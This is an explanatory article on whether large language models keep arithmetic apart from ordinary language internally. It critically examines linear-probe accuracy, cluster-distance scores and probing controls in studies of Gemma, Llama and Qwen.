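# Do large language models represent arithmetic separately from ordinary language?

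## What it would mean for a model to keep arithmetic apart from language

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next small piece from everything that came before. Researchers have asked whether such a network handles arithmetic and ordinary language in different parts, as the human brain appears to do. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, found that a simple classifier could distinguish the network's internal states for equations from those for ordinary text with 100% accuracy at every layer after the embedding layer. But "separate" can mean several things, and the classifier tests only one of them.

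### From text to hidden states

The models in these studies are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. A program first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or symbols. Numbers and words then enter the model in the same way. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from the field of mathematics education, concludes that for a language model "every task is a word problem". A standard transformer has no part built specifically for numbers, so if it represents equations and sentences in different places, that separation arose in training.

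The embedding layer, which is a lookup table, then gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The same token always gets the same vector from this table, so a question mark at the end of an equation starts out identical to one at the end of a sentence.

The layers that follow change this. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two blocks, attention and feed-forward, that both add something to a token's running vector. As an equation, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in much the same form, the vector *h* after layer *l* is

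*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention(*l*) + feed-forward(*l*)

so no layer starts afresh. It adds a correction to the sum of everything the earlier layers contributed.

The attention block brings in information from other tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the vectors at those positions by their weights and by a learned matrix, and adds up the results. The weights sum to one and depend on the vectors, so a head at the question mark in "2*2-3=?" might put most of its weight on the minus sign, but in another equation it might put most of its weight on a different token.

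The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the model's neurons. Each neuron responds to one pattern in the incoming vector and adds one fixed vector to the total, in proportion to its response. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token.

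A token's hidden state is the vector that represents it in the model after a given layer. This vector has the same length at every layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model with the widely used Llama design that has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. With those numbers as coordinates, each hidden state is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the representation space of that layer. A "region" for arithmetic means a part of this space, not a particular chip or stretch of layers.

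A model produces one hidden state per token at each layer, and studies of this question mostly use only the last token's. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input. The model also predicts the next token from this position, and for "2*2-3=?" that token should be the answer.

Experiments support looking for arithmetic at the last token of a sum. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of the form A+B+C while limiting how information moved between tokens. For roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's computation with an average over many other sums, which preserved the fact that the token stood in a three-term sum but erased the values of the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the others for two layers, and after that only to itself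 and a marker that opens every text. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the intact model solved. The figure for multiplying two numbers was only 71%, so the scheme does not capture everything the model does.

The experiment also helps interpret the early layers. If the last token doesn't need information from the other numbers until the middle of the model, a difference between equations and sentences that appears at the first layer probably has little to do with calculation and more likely reflects the type of text in the input.

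### Four senses of "separate"

People who say that a model keeps arithmetic apart from language may be making any of four claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. A flat boundary can tell the two kinds of input apart. The hidden states of "2*2-3=?" and other equations lie on one side of it, and those of "What is the atomic number of hydrogen?" and other sentences on the other. The test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states.
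2. The two kinds of input form distant clusters. The state for "2*2-3=?" lies close to the one for "3*1-2=?" and far from that of any sentence. Measures that compare distances within and between clusters test this.
3. The two abilities use different directions in the representation space, or different neurons. The neurons that change the answer when "86 + 15" becomes "86 + 16" are not the ones that change "is" to "are" when "the key" becomes "the keys". Researchers test this by tracing circuits, small parts of a model's computation that suffice to reproduce its behaviour on a task, or by ranking neurons by their effect on the answer.
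4. The model can lose one ability and keep the other. With certain neurons out of action it gets 86 + 15 wrong and still writes "the keys are". The test is ablation, in which researchers remove or replace the activity of chosen neurons and see what fails.

The addition and keys examples come from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, in which Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons important to each of 46 tasks and then ablated them.

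None of these claims guarantees the next. For example, two long strips of points can lie side by side with a very narrow gap between them. A straight line separates the strips perfectly, but a point in one strip is closer to its neighbours across the gap than to the far end of its own strip, so the strips would not count as two distant clusters by any sensible distance measure.

Distant clusters, in turn, are compatible with common machinery. A model could give every equation a large value along a single direction, in effect a label marking the input as an equation, and process everything else about it with the neurons that also process sentences. The clusters would lie far apart all the same. (The talk of "directions" has a reason. The individual coordinates of a hidden state have no special standing, so a property can lie along any mixture of them. Neurons are different, because the non-linear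 function acts on each one separately, and as Ferrando and colleagues explain, this makes a single neuron likelier to mean something by itself.)

The easiest mistake is to infer separate abilities from different neurons, because a neuron can be more active for one kind of input without being needed for it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes an example involving human languages rather than arithmetic. Tang and colleagues (2024) identified neurons that respond more strongly to one language and reported that deactivating them hurt the model's performance in that language. Le and Li (2026) intervened directly and found that neurons chosen this way scored near zero on a measure of language-specific function.

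Circuits are better evidence than activity because researchers identify them by looking for parts that affect the output. But two circuits can share only a few connections and still both depend on them. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) say of their own measurements that little structural overlap need not mean that two mechanisms work independently.

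A boundary or gap between clusters shows a representational dissociation, meaning that two kinds of input produce distinguishable internal states. Damage that removes one ability and largely spares the other shows a functional dissociation. Kisako and colleagues (2025) claim only the representational kind. They write in their limitations section that anyone who claims the abilities themselves are dissociated should be able to design interventions that hurt only linguistic knowledge or only a specific kind of reasoning. *The LLM Language Network*, by AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, describes an early attempt at such an intervention. They applied a procedure that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain to 18 models, found units selective for language, and then ablated those units.

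### Why anyone asks

Philosophers and neurologists were arguing over whether human thought depends on language long before language models existed. Brain imaging added evidence to that debate by showing that areas that respond to sentences show little activity while people do arithmetic.

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, applied the distinction to language models by separating two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of a language right, such as accepting "blick" but not "bnick" as a possible English word, or using the plural "are" in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" comes just before it. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. The paper discusses four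 of these: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as a story unfolds, and social reasoning. Arithmetic falls under formal reasoning.

They wrote partly to stop people from assuming that a system reasons well because it writes fluently, or that it is a poor model of language because it reasons badly. But they also speculated that a model that mastered both competences would need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for them. Designers could build in the separation, or it could emerge in training.

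Some of the evidence for that proposal is out of date. It relied on failures such as GPT-4's trouble with sums of many digits, but within a year Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) wrote in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that further training had markedly improved the reasoning of recent models. Even if models are now competent at both language and reasoning, it remains an open question whether they became so by developing the split that Mahowald and colleagues expected. Hanna and colleagues point out that if there is no split, creating one may require new architectures or training methods. If there is a split but models still reason poorly, that would suggest that separation is not enough to make a model reason well. The answer also matters to researchers who use language models to predict activity in the human brain, because a model organised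 very differently from the brain is a more doubtful stand-in for it.

Han and colleagues have a further reason, which concerns the brain's energy use. Neural activity uses a lot of energy (the brain takes roughly a fifth of the body's supply), and reserving a set of neurons for each kind of task keeps most of them inactive most of the time. Specialisation in people might therefore be only a way to save energy. Training a language model doesn't penalise neurons for being active, so a similar division of labour in a model would show that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy.

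Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think the case for a distinct language network in the human brain relies too heavily on one imaging method, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all. Hanna and colleagues make no claim about the brain and treat the split as a hypothesis to test in models. This seems the right approach, because what a model does with "86 + 15" does not depend on how neuroscientists resolve their dispute.

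### Why arithmetic

Arithmetic is unusually easy to control in experiments, compared with other kinds of thinking. The same problem can be written as "2 * 1 + 3" or "two times one plus three", so researchers can change the wording without changing the calculation. They can also keep the expression the same and change the task. Kisako and colleagues (2026) asked models either to calculate an expression or to write the same expression in words. If a model's internals differ between the two tasks, the characters in the expression cannot explain the difference. In another task, models only had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, which isolates a single step of the problem. It would be hard to separate the parts of a task this cleanly in an area such as social reasoning.

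Arithmetic also resembles grammar in that both build larger units out of smaller ones and allow the same string of elements to group in different ways. The 2026 study pairs "2 + (3 * 1)" and "(2 * 3) + 1" with the two groupings in "cat (deeply sleeps)" and "(cute cat) sleeps". Linguists have long debated whether this resemblance is more than superficial. It makes arithmetic a demanding test of separation, because a model that reuses its machinery for grammar anywhere outside language is likely to do so for nested expressions. Neuroscientists have often used arithmetic for the same purpose, so results from models can be compared with theirs.

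This choice means that the distinction between language and arithmetic differs from Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. In the 2025 study, Kisako and colleagues count questions such as the one about the atomic number of hydrogen as language because answering them requires no calculation, whereas Mahowald and colleagues class factual knowledge as functional competence. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they are interested in whether an input involves an arithmetic operation.

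Simple sums are also a small part of mathematics. Calculating (2+3)*4 differs from manipulating (a+b)*c, which has no numerical answer, and both differ from solving a word problem. Someone who reads that John has one book and gets two more has to extract the sum 1+2 from the sentences before calculating it, so a model that kept language and arithmetic strictly apart would need some way to pass the sum from one to the other.

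## Telling equations from sentences with a linear classifier

Kisako and colleagues (2025) tested for the weakest kind of separation, a flat boundary between equations and ordinary text, and their linear probe got a perfect score. The score is less informative than it looks because the same classifier also separates many other kinds of text, and a thousand points in a space of several thousand dimensions are very easy to divide.

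### Inputs, models and hidden states

Kisako and colleagues prepared six sets of inputs. They trained and tested the main classifier on four, and kept the two that combine language with arithmetic for a later analysis.

| Set | Size | Example | Label in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain texts | 500 (100 each in English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic) | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | language |
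| Number questions | 200 (100 each in English and Chinese) | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | language |
| Digit equations | 100 | 3*1-2=? | arithmetic |
| Spelled-out equations | 200 (the digit equations in English and in Chinese) | three times one minus two equals? | arithmetic |
| Fill-in equations | 200 (adapted from the number questions) | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | none |
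| Word problems | not stated | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber … | none |

The plain texts come from MADLAD, a large multilingual corpus. They span five languages to make the language region as broad as possible, so that equations are less likely to fall outside it just because it is small. The number questions prevent the classifier from succeeding only by detecting that a text is about numbers. The digit equations use addition, subtraction and multiplication, with answers from 1 to 10. Each equation is also spelled out once in English and once in Chinese, so that the classifier cannot identify arithmetic by digits alone.

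The plain texts had no instruction before them. Every other input followed an instruction that began "Please answer the following question by providing numbers alone", which was meant to prompt the model for the same kind of output each time.

Kisako and colleagues used three models from 2024: Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each has between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was further trained to follow instructions. The researchers recorded the hidden state of the last input token at each layer, so the four labelled sets gave 1,000 points per layer, 700 for language and 300 for arithmetic.

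### How a support vector machine draws the boundary

The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It has one weight for each number in the hidden state, which together form a vector *w*, and a constant *b*. For a hidden state *h* it computes the score

*w* · *h* + *b*

by multiplying each number in *h* by its weight, adding up the products, and adding *b*. If the score is positive, the classifier labels the input arithmetic, and if it is negative, language. The points with a score of exactly zero make up the boundary, a hyperplane.

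When two sets of points are separable at all, there are usually infinitely many hyperplanes that separate them. A support vector machine picks the one that leaves the most room on both sides, which is called the large-margin objective. Training solves this problem:

minimise ½‖*w*‖² + *C* × (*ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ + … + *ξ*ₙ)

subject to *y*ᵢ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point *i*

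Here *y*ᵢ is +1 for arithmetic and −1 for language, and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose first that every *ξ* is zero. Then each arithmetic point must score at least 1 and each language point at most −1. A point that scores exactly 1 or −1 lies 1/‖*w*‖ from the boundary, so the empty strip between the two sets is 2/‖*w*‖ wide and gets wider as *w* gets shorter.

For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with an equation at (2, 0) and a sentence at (0, 0). The solution is *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −1. The scores are 1 and −1, the boundary runs halfway between the points, and the strip is 2 wide. If the equation is at (4, 0) instead, the solution is *w* = (0.5, 0) with the same *b*, and the strip is 4 wide.

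The *ξ* terms, called slack, allow exceptions. A point with a slack between 0 and 1 lies inside the strip but on the correct side of the boundary, and a point with a slack above 1 lies on the wrong side. *C* sets the penalty for these exceptions. Kisako and colleagues set *C* to 1, the default in the software library they used, so they did not tune the classifier to get their result.

They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the 1,000 points into five equal parts, trained the classifier on four (800 points), tested it on the fifth (200 points), and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They then averaged the five accuracies. A classifier that always answered "language" would be right for 700 of the 1,000 points, so the baseline is 70% rather than 50%.

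### Perfect accuracy within the groups as well as between them

For Gemma, the classifier's held-out accuracy was 100% at every layer except the embedding layer. Kisako and colleagues plot the results for the other two models in an appendix. They conclude that equations and language occupy separate regions from the first layer on.

But they also ran the classifier inside each group. It separated plain texts from number questions with 100% accuracy, although both count as language, and digit equations from spelled-out equations with 100% accuracy, although both express the same calculations. They interpret these results as smaller clusters inside the two larger regions. That may be right, but accuracy alone can't establish it. If the classifier scores 100% on every division, its scores can't show that the one between language and arithmetic is the main one.

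There are seven ways to divide four sets into two groups, and "language against arithmetic" is one of them. Another groups plain texts with digit equations, and number questions with spelled-out equations, which matches no ability anyone has proposed. If each set forms a compact cloud, and the centres of the four clouds do not all lie in one plane, then a flat boundary exists for each of the seven divisions, so the classifier would probably do very well on the meaningless ones too. Kisako and colleagues do not report testing the classifier on meaningless divisions. The test would be easy to run, and a clearly lower score on those divisions would strengthen their case considerably.

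Perfect separation also seems to be common for other kinds of text. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, applied support vector machines to scientific abstracts from six fields, testing all 15 pairs of fields. All 15 pairs were perfectly separable in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the best layer of Gemma 2 9B, every pair was except computer science and electrical engineering. Most pairs stayed highly separable even after the researchers masked many of the rarer, more technical words. Such separability is probably not enough to show that the models have a separate faculty for each field.

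The fields, however, became easier to separate towards the last layers, whereas equations could be separated from language at the first. This could mean that the division between equations and language is more basic to the model, or that it is more superficial, because telling physics from mathematics requires some understanding of an abstract and spotting an equation does not. The second explanation seems more likely, because in the early layers the last token of a sum needs little information from the earlier numbers.

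Saglam and colleagues also gave instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral the same questions with and without an added sentence of about 15 tokens, which told the model to think step by step. The hidden states for the two sets of prompts were linearly separable, even more consistently than those for the scientific fields. In the study of equations, the number questions came with an instruction and the plain texts did not, so the instruction alone could explain the 100% score for separating them. It cannot explain why the number questions separate from the equations, which had the same instruction.

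Nobody appears to have repeated the equation test on newer models. Kisako and colleagues (2026) used newer Qwen models in their follow-up, but they compared circuits and did not rerun the classifier. The result rests on three fairly small models from 2024. Larger models are unlikely to fail the test, however, because in the study of scientific fields, the larger versions within each model family separated the fields better.

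### Why a thousand points are so easy to divide

Kisako and colleagues write that perfect accuracy on the test set shows that a separating hyperplane exists, but one was almost certain to exist for this many points.

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of a set of points a hyperplane can reproduce. With two labels, there are 2^*N* ways to label *N* points. Suppose the points are in general position, which means roughly that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on for higher dimensions. Then in *d* dimensions a hyperplane can reproduce

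2 × [(*N* − 1 choose 0) + (*N* − 1 choose 1) + … + (*N* − 1 choose *d*)]

of those labellings, where "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*.

For four points on a sheet of paper, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, a straight line cannot reproduce the two labellings in which diagonally opposite corners have the same label and adjacent corners have different labels. In three dimensions, the formula has another term and the total is 16, so a plane can reproduce every labelling. In general, once *d* is at least *N* − 1, a hyperplane can reproduce any labelling, even a random one.

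Each hidden state in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 3,585 hidden states into two groups, however they are labelled. Kisako and colleagues used only 1,000. A perfect fit to the training data would therefore have been almost no evidence that the model represents equations and sentences differently.

Hidden states can violate general position because they are not random points. Saglam and colleagues found that a few directions, often under 10% of the total, accounted for nearly all the variation in the hidden states for scientific abstracts. But the states still varied slightly in every other direction, which is enough for the theorem to apply. The clearest violation in the equation study is at the embedding layer, where all inputs that end in a question mark are the same point, so no boundary can separate them.

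One solution is to use far more data. Saglam and colleagues dropped two fields because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, which they say would make the sets trivially separable. The remaining fields had between 14,560 and 20,000 abstracts each, so any pair had more than 30,000 points in at most 5,120 dimensions. A random labelling of that many points has practically no chance of being separable, so a perfect fit is informative in itself. They also set *C* to 10¹⁰, which penalizes margin violations so heavily that the classifier finds a perfect boundary if there is one.

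### What the held-out score adds

The other solution is to test on new points, as Kisako and colleagues did. If the labels were random, a boundary fitted to 800 points would not help classify the remaining 200. Accuracy on those 200 would be between 58%, from guessing each label as often as it occurs, and 70%, from always guessing "language". A score of 100% shows a regularity that carries over from the training inputs to the test inputs.

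The classifier made no mistakes on 1,000 held-out predictions, which would usually put its true error rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound assumes the inputs are unrelated, but the 300 arithmetic inputs are 100 equations in three versions each. "3*1-2=?" can be in the test set while "three times one minus two equals?" is in the training set. The paper doesn't mention any step to keep the versions together. If the data were split randomly into fifths, about 96% of the arithmetic test items would have at least one counterpart in the training set. Counting equations instead of versions leaves only 100 independent cases, which raises the bound on the error rate for new equations to about 3%.

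This overlap probably did not produce the result. The equations are so alike (short, with the same three operations and small answers) that a classifier trained on 80 of them would almost certainly classify the other 20 correctly in any version. But for the same reason, the held-out score shows only that the boundary works for more inputs from the same templates. A boundary learned from one collection of texts can fail on another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts scored close to 100% on data like their training data, but as much as 91 percentage points lower on other datasets.

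Kisako and colleagues tested their trained classifier on arithmetic in other formats. It classified the fill-in equations and the word problems as language at every layer, so it detects something narrower than the presence of a calculation.

### Controls for probes

Researchers have argued for years about what we can infer about a model from a successful probe. A hidden state preserves much of its input, so a powerful enough classifier with enough examples can learn to extract almost anything from it. In that case the classifier has learned the task itself, and its success is weak evidence of how the model organises information.

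In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to assign words one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always have label 12 and "ran" label 37. Since these labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only learn them by memorising which word goes with which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

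A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, which has meaningless labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one non-linear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the non-linear probe did almost as well on the meaningless labels, which supports using a linear classifier for the equations. Linear probes can still memorise a good deal, since 71.2% is far above chance for 45 labels.

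Hidden states from an untrained network would be another useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang put ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, and a linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, because random weights scramble information without destroying it. An untrained transformer given an equation would also mix some information from the earlier tokens into the last token's hidden state, which might be enough for a classifier to tell digits from words. Kisako and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the separation, especially at the first layer, is due to training.

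They also report no control task, though the right one is not obvious. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to apply to properties of whole sentences. A probe can memorise words that appear in both the training and test data, but whole texts mostly do not recur. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) describes a simpler control, which shuffles the labels across the dataset ten times and averages the results. With shuffled labels, the expected score for the equations would be the 58% to 70% given above, so selectivity would be at least 30 points. But this control would add little, because testing on held-out data already rules out the kind of memorising it detects.

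A better control would target a particular shortcut, as those in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) do. The paper used probes to predict, from hidden states in a model's written-out reasoning, whether patching (copying a state into another run of the model) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states from the same position a single random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

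Both the individual equations and the sets recur in the equation study. To test whether the classifier recognises individual equations, researchers could give each of the 100 equations a random label shared by all three of its versions. If the classifier predicted these labels better than chance, it would be recognising equations across formats, and the overlap between training and test data would matter. To test whether it recognises sets, they could give every item in a set the same label, which again produces the seven divisions of the four sets.

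*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that a representation cannot contain the information for a task with random labels. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. Judged by selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection has some force, because if a word's identity is easy to read from a hidden state, that is a property of the hidden state, and a probe that uses it is not relying on memory alone.

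Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check and takes a high value to mean that the representation encodes the property being tested. That conclusion is too strong for a study like this one. Random labels break every regularity at once, so a probe that is more accurate on the real labels has found some regularity, but it could be either the presence of a calculation or the word "equals".

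*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used a text-only classifier to check probes that distinguish operations, including arithmetic, in a model's reasoning. The words alone were informative, but probes on hidden states did better in all three models. In a further check on a restricted set of examples, the probes still reached an average AUROC of 0.917 across five operations. Arithmetic exceeded chance by the smallest margin.

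In the equation study, a classifier that only counted words and symbols would probably also reach 100%, because the English spelled-out equations consist of number words, "plus", "minus", "times" and "equals". The hidden states could then only tie with this text-only baseline. The original result would still be true, but the probe would have detected a difference that was already obvious in the input. Testing whether the model adds anything of its own would require harder inputs.

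### Information a model has and information it uses

Even if a future version of the experiment passed all these controls, the probe would only show that the information is present in the hidden states, and the model might not use it.

Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing. The model and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's accuracy does not show how the model produces its output. He describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states. Similarly, a language model's hidden states could encode that its input is an equation without this information affecting the answer.

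He also reviews experiments that measured the effect of changing the hidden states. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's states, and the model got better at making verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the direction it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this with new probes. Removing some properties that probes could read easily had little effect on the model. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

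Saglam and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type with their instruction to reason step by step. They took the average hidden state for questions with the instruction, subtracted the average for questions without it, and added the difference to the last token's state for new questions. The model then reasoned step by step without being told to. They call this evidence preliminary, but it connects a separable difference in hidden states to the model's behavior.

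The support vector machine's *w* may not be the direction that the model uses for arithmetic. With 800 training points in 3,584 dimensions, *w* can shift along at least 2,784 independent directions without changing any training point's score. The large-margin objective selects the shortest *w*, which is a sensible rule for a classifier but doesn't take into account which directions the model uses.

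Researchers could still use the classifier as the starting point for an experiment. They could remove the direction that separates equations from text, along with any others that new probes find, then check whether Gemma still answers "3*1-2=?" with 1 and still writes grammatical sentences. If only the arithmetic failed, that would connect the boundary to an ability. If neither changed, the distinction would be present in the model but unnecessary for either task. Kisako and colleagues ran no intervention of this kind.

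## Measuring how far apart the clusters lie

A classifier can reach perfect accuracy whether the clusters are close together or far apart, so Kisako and colleagues also measured the distance between them.

Raw distances would be hard to interpret because hidden states have no natural unit, so a gap of 10 might be huge at one layer and trivial at another. A useful measure has to compare the gap between clusters with their spread. Kisako and colleagues used the generalized discrimination value (GDV). Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018) designed it in *How deep is deep enough?* to track how neural networks separate classes of images from layer to layer.

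### How to calculate the GDV

Take the hidden states of all inputs in both classes at one layer. In each of the *D* dimensions, subtract the mean *μ* of all inputs, divide by their standard deviation *σ*, and halve the result:

*s* = ½ × (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

This gives every dimension the same variance, so a few dimensions with very large values can't dominate the distances. The halving only sets the scale of the final score.

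Next, calculate the average straight-line distance between two points of the same class, *d*(*A*) for one class and *d*(*B*) for the other, and the average distance *d*(*A*, *B*) between a point in one class and a point in the other. Then

GDV = [½ × (*d*(*A*) + *d*(*B*)) − *d*(*A*, *B*)] / √*D*

With more than two classes, the first term is averaged over all classes and the second over all pairs of classes. Distances grow roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions *D*, so dividing by √*D* makes layers of different widths comparable.

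Suppose two sentences lie at 0 and 2 on a single dimension, and two equations lie at 8 and 10. The average distance is 2 within each class and 8 between the classes, and the standard deviation of all four points is 4.12. Standardising the values and then halving them divides every distance by 8.25, so the GDV is (2 − 8) / 8.25, or −0.73.

Adding a constant vector to every hidden state, multiplying them all by the same number, or reordering the dimensions doesn't change the score. It also barely changed, from −0.72 to −0.71, when Schilling and colleagues copied one coordinate of two-dimensional test data into a third dimension. The journal version, *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks* (Schilling, Maier and colleagues, 2021), reports that a given layer reaches nearly the same GDV after training whatever weights the network started with.

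Kisako and colleagues describe the GDV as invariant to scaling and transformation, which is too broad. When Schilling and colleagues applied random linear transformations to 10,000 artificial datasets, the scores changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, which is large relative to the average score of −0.115.

### Perfect separation with a score near zero

The GDV is easy to work out for two classes of equal size that follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same spread in every dimension. Let *w* be the variance within each class after standardising but before halving. The total variance is 1, so the class means must lie at plus and minus √(1 − *w*). With thousands of dimensions, the average distance within a class, divided by √*D*, is very close to √(*w*/2), and the average distance between classes is close to √(1 − *w*/2). The GDV is the difference:

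GDV ≈ √(*w*/2) − √(1 − *w*/2)

| Variance within each class | Class means | GDV | Score if the within-class distances are summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 0.9 | ±0.316 | −0.07 | +0.60 |
| 0.5 | ±0.707 | −0.37 | +0.13 |
| 0.1 | ±0.949 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| 0 | ±1 | −1 | −1 |

A GDV of −1 means that all equations share one hidden state and all sentences share another. Schilling and colleagues call this perfect class separability, but it is a much stronger condition than linear separability.

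In the row with a GDV of −0.07, each class mean is only a third of a within-class standard deviation from the midpoint in any single dimension, so the best cut-off in that dimension would classify 63% of inputs correctly. But Gemma's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions. If these vary independently, combining them puts each class mean about 20 standard deviations from the boundary, which makes misclassification practically impossible. The score stays at −0.07 because dividing by √*D* cancels the benefit of having many dimensions. Dimensions in a real model are correlated, so the benefit would be smaller, but the example shows how a classifier can be perfect even when the score is near zero.

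Something similar happens in a real model. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, gave BERT, an older language model with 768 numbers per hidden state, 800 sentences from fiction. The sentences used four grammatical patterns, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". The lowest GDV at any layer was about −0.072, yet linear classifiers identified the pattern with over 90% accuracy from the second layer on, where guessing would give 25%. (With four equally large classes the GDV can't fall below about −0.82, but −0.072 is small on that scale too.)

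The score also depends on how a difference is distributed over the dimensions. In the example with a GDV of −0.07, the difference between the class means is spread over all 3,584 dimensions. Rotating the whole cloud of points so that this difference lies along one dimension leaves the raw distances between points unchanged and the classes just as separable. But standardising then shrinks that dimension to the same spread as the others, and the GDV becomes about −0.0002. This is a weakness for hidden states, because their individual coordinates have no special meaning.

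### What a negative score means

Kisako and colleagues print a simplified formula, *d*(*A*) + *d*(*B*) − *d*(*A*, *B*), which adds the two within-class distances where the original averages them. The last column of the table shows the effect. Two classes that overlap completely would score +0.71 with the printed formula, but zero with the original, and zero is also the score the paper gives for complete overlap. The most likely explanation is that they calculated the original GDV and oversimplified its formula in the paper.

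The difference matters because their argument relies on the scores being negative. With the formula as printed, two classes like those in the table would get a negative score only if *w* were below 0.4, which corresponds to a true GDV below about −0.45, a substantial separation. With the original formula, a negative score means very little, because any two collections of text that differ at all in their hidden states will have a negative GDV, apart from sampling noise. This is because the GDV for two classes is minus one half of the energy distance between them, divided by √*D*, and the energy distance is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

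The GDV is again about −0.07 when two equally large classes share a centre but one has nine times the variance of the other. Kisako and colleagues compared web texts in five languages with short equations built from a few templates, so some of their negative score could come from a difference in spread. Spread can't be the whole explanation, because a flat boundary separated their two classes, which it couldn't have done if the classes had the same centre.

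### The distances in the three models

The GDV was negative throughout in Llama and Qwen, and for most pairs of sets at most layers in Gemma. Kisako and colleagues found no clear ordering among the pairs that combine an arithmetic set with a language set. Plain texts were as far from digit equations as from spelled-out equations, even though spelled-out equations share an alphabet, and sometimes a language, with the plain texts. The researchers take this as a sign that the type of character does not drive the separation.

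The comparison is not very sensitive, though. Most of the plain texts are in neither English nor Chinese, so the average distance between plain texts and spelled-out equations includes many pairs in different languages, such as an Arabic text and an equation in English words. These pairs would hide any closeness between English texts and English equations.

The same researchers did find such closeness with a different measure in a March 2025 paper for a Japanese conference, 木迫, 栗林 and 笹野 (2025), *大規模言語モデル内部における言語と計算領域の区分* (roughly, "The division between language and calculation regions inside large language models"). They divided another set's average distance from the centre of the plain texts by the plain texts' own average distance from that centre. A value above 1 means that the other set lies farther from the centre, on average, than the plain texts do.

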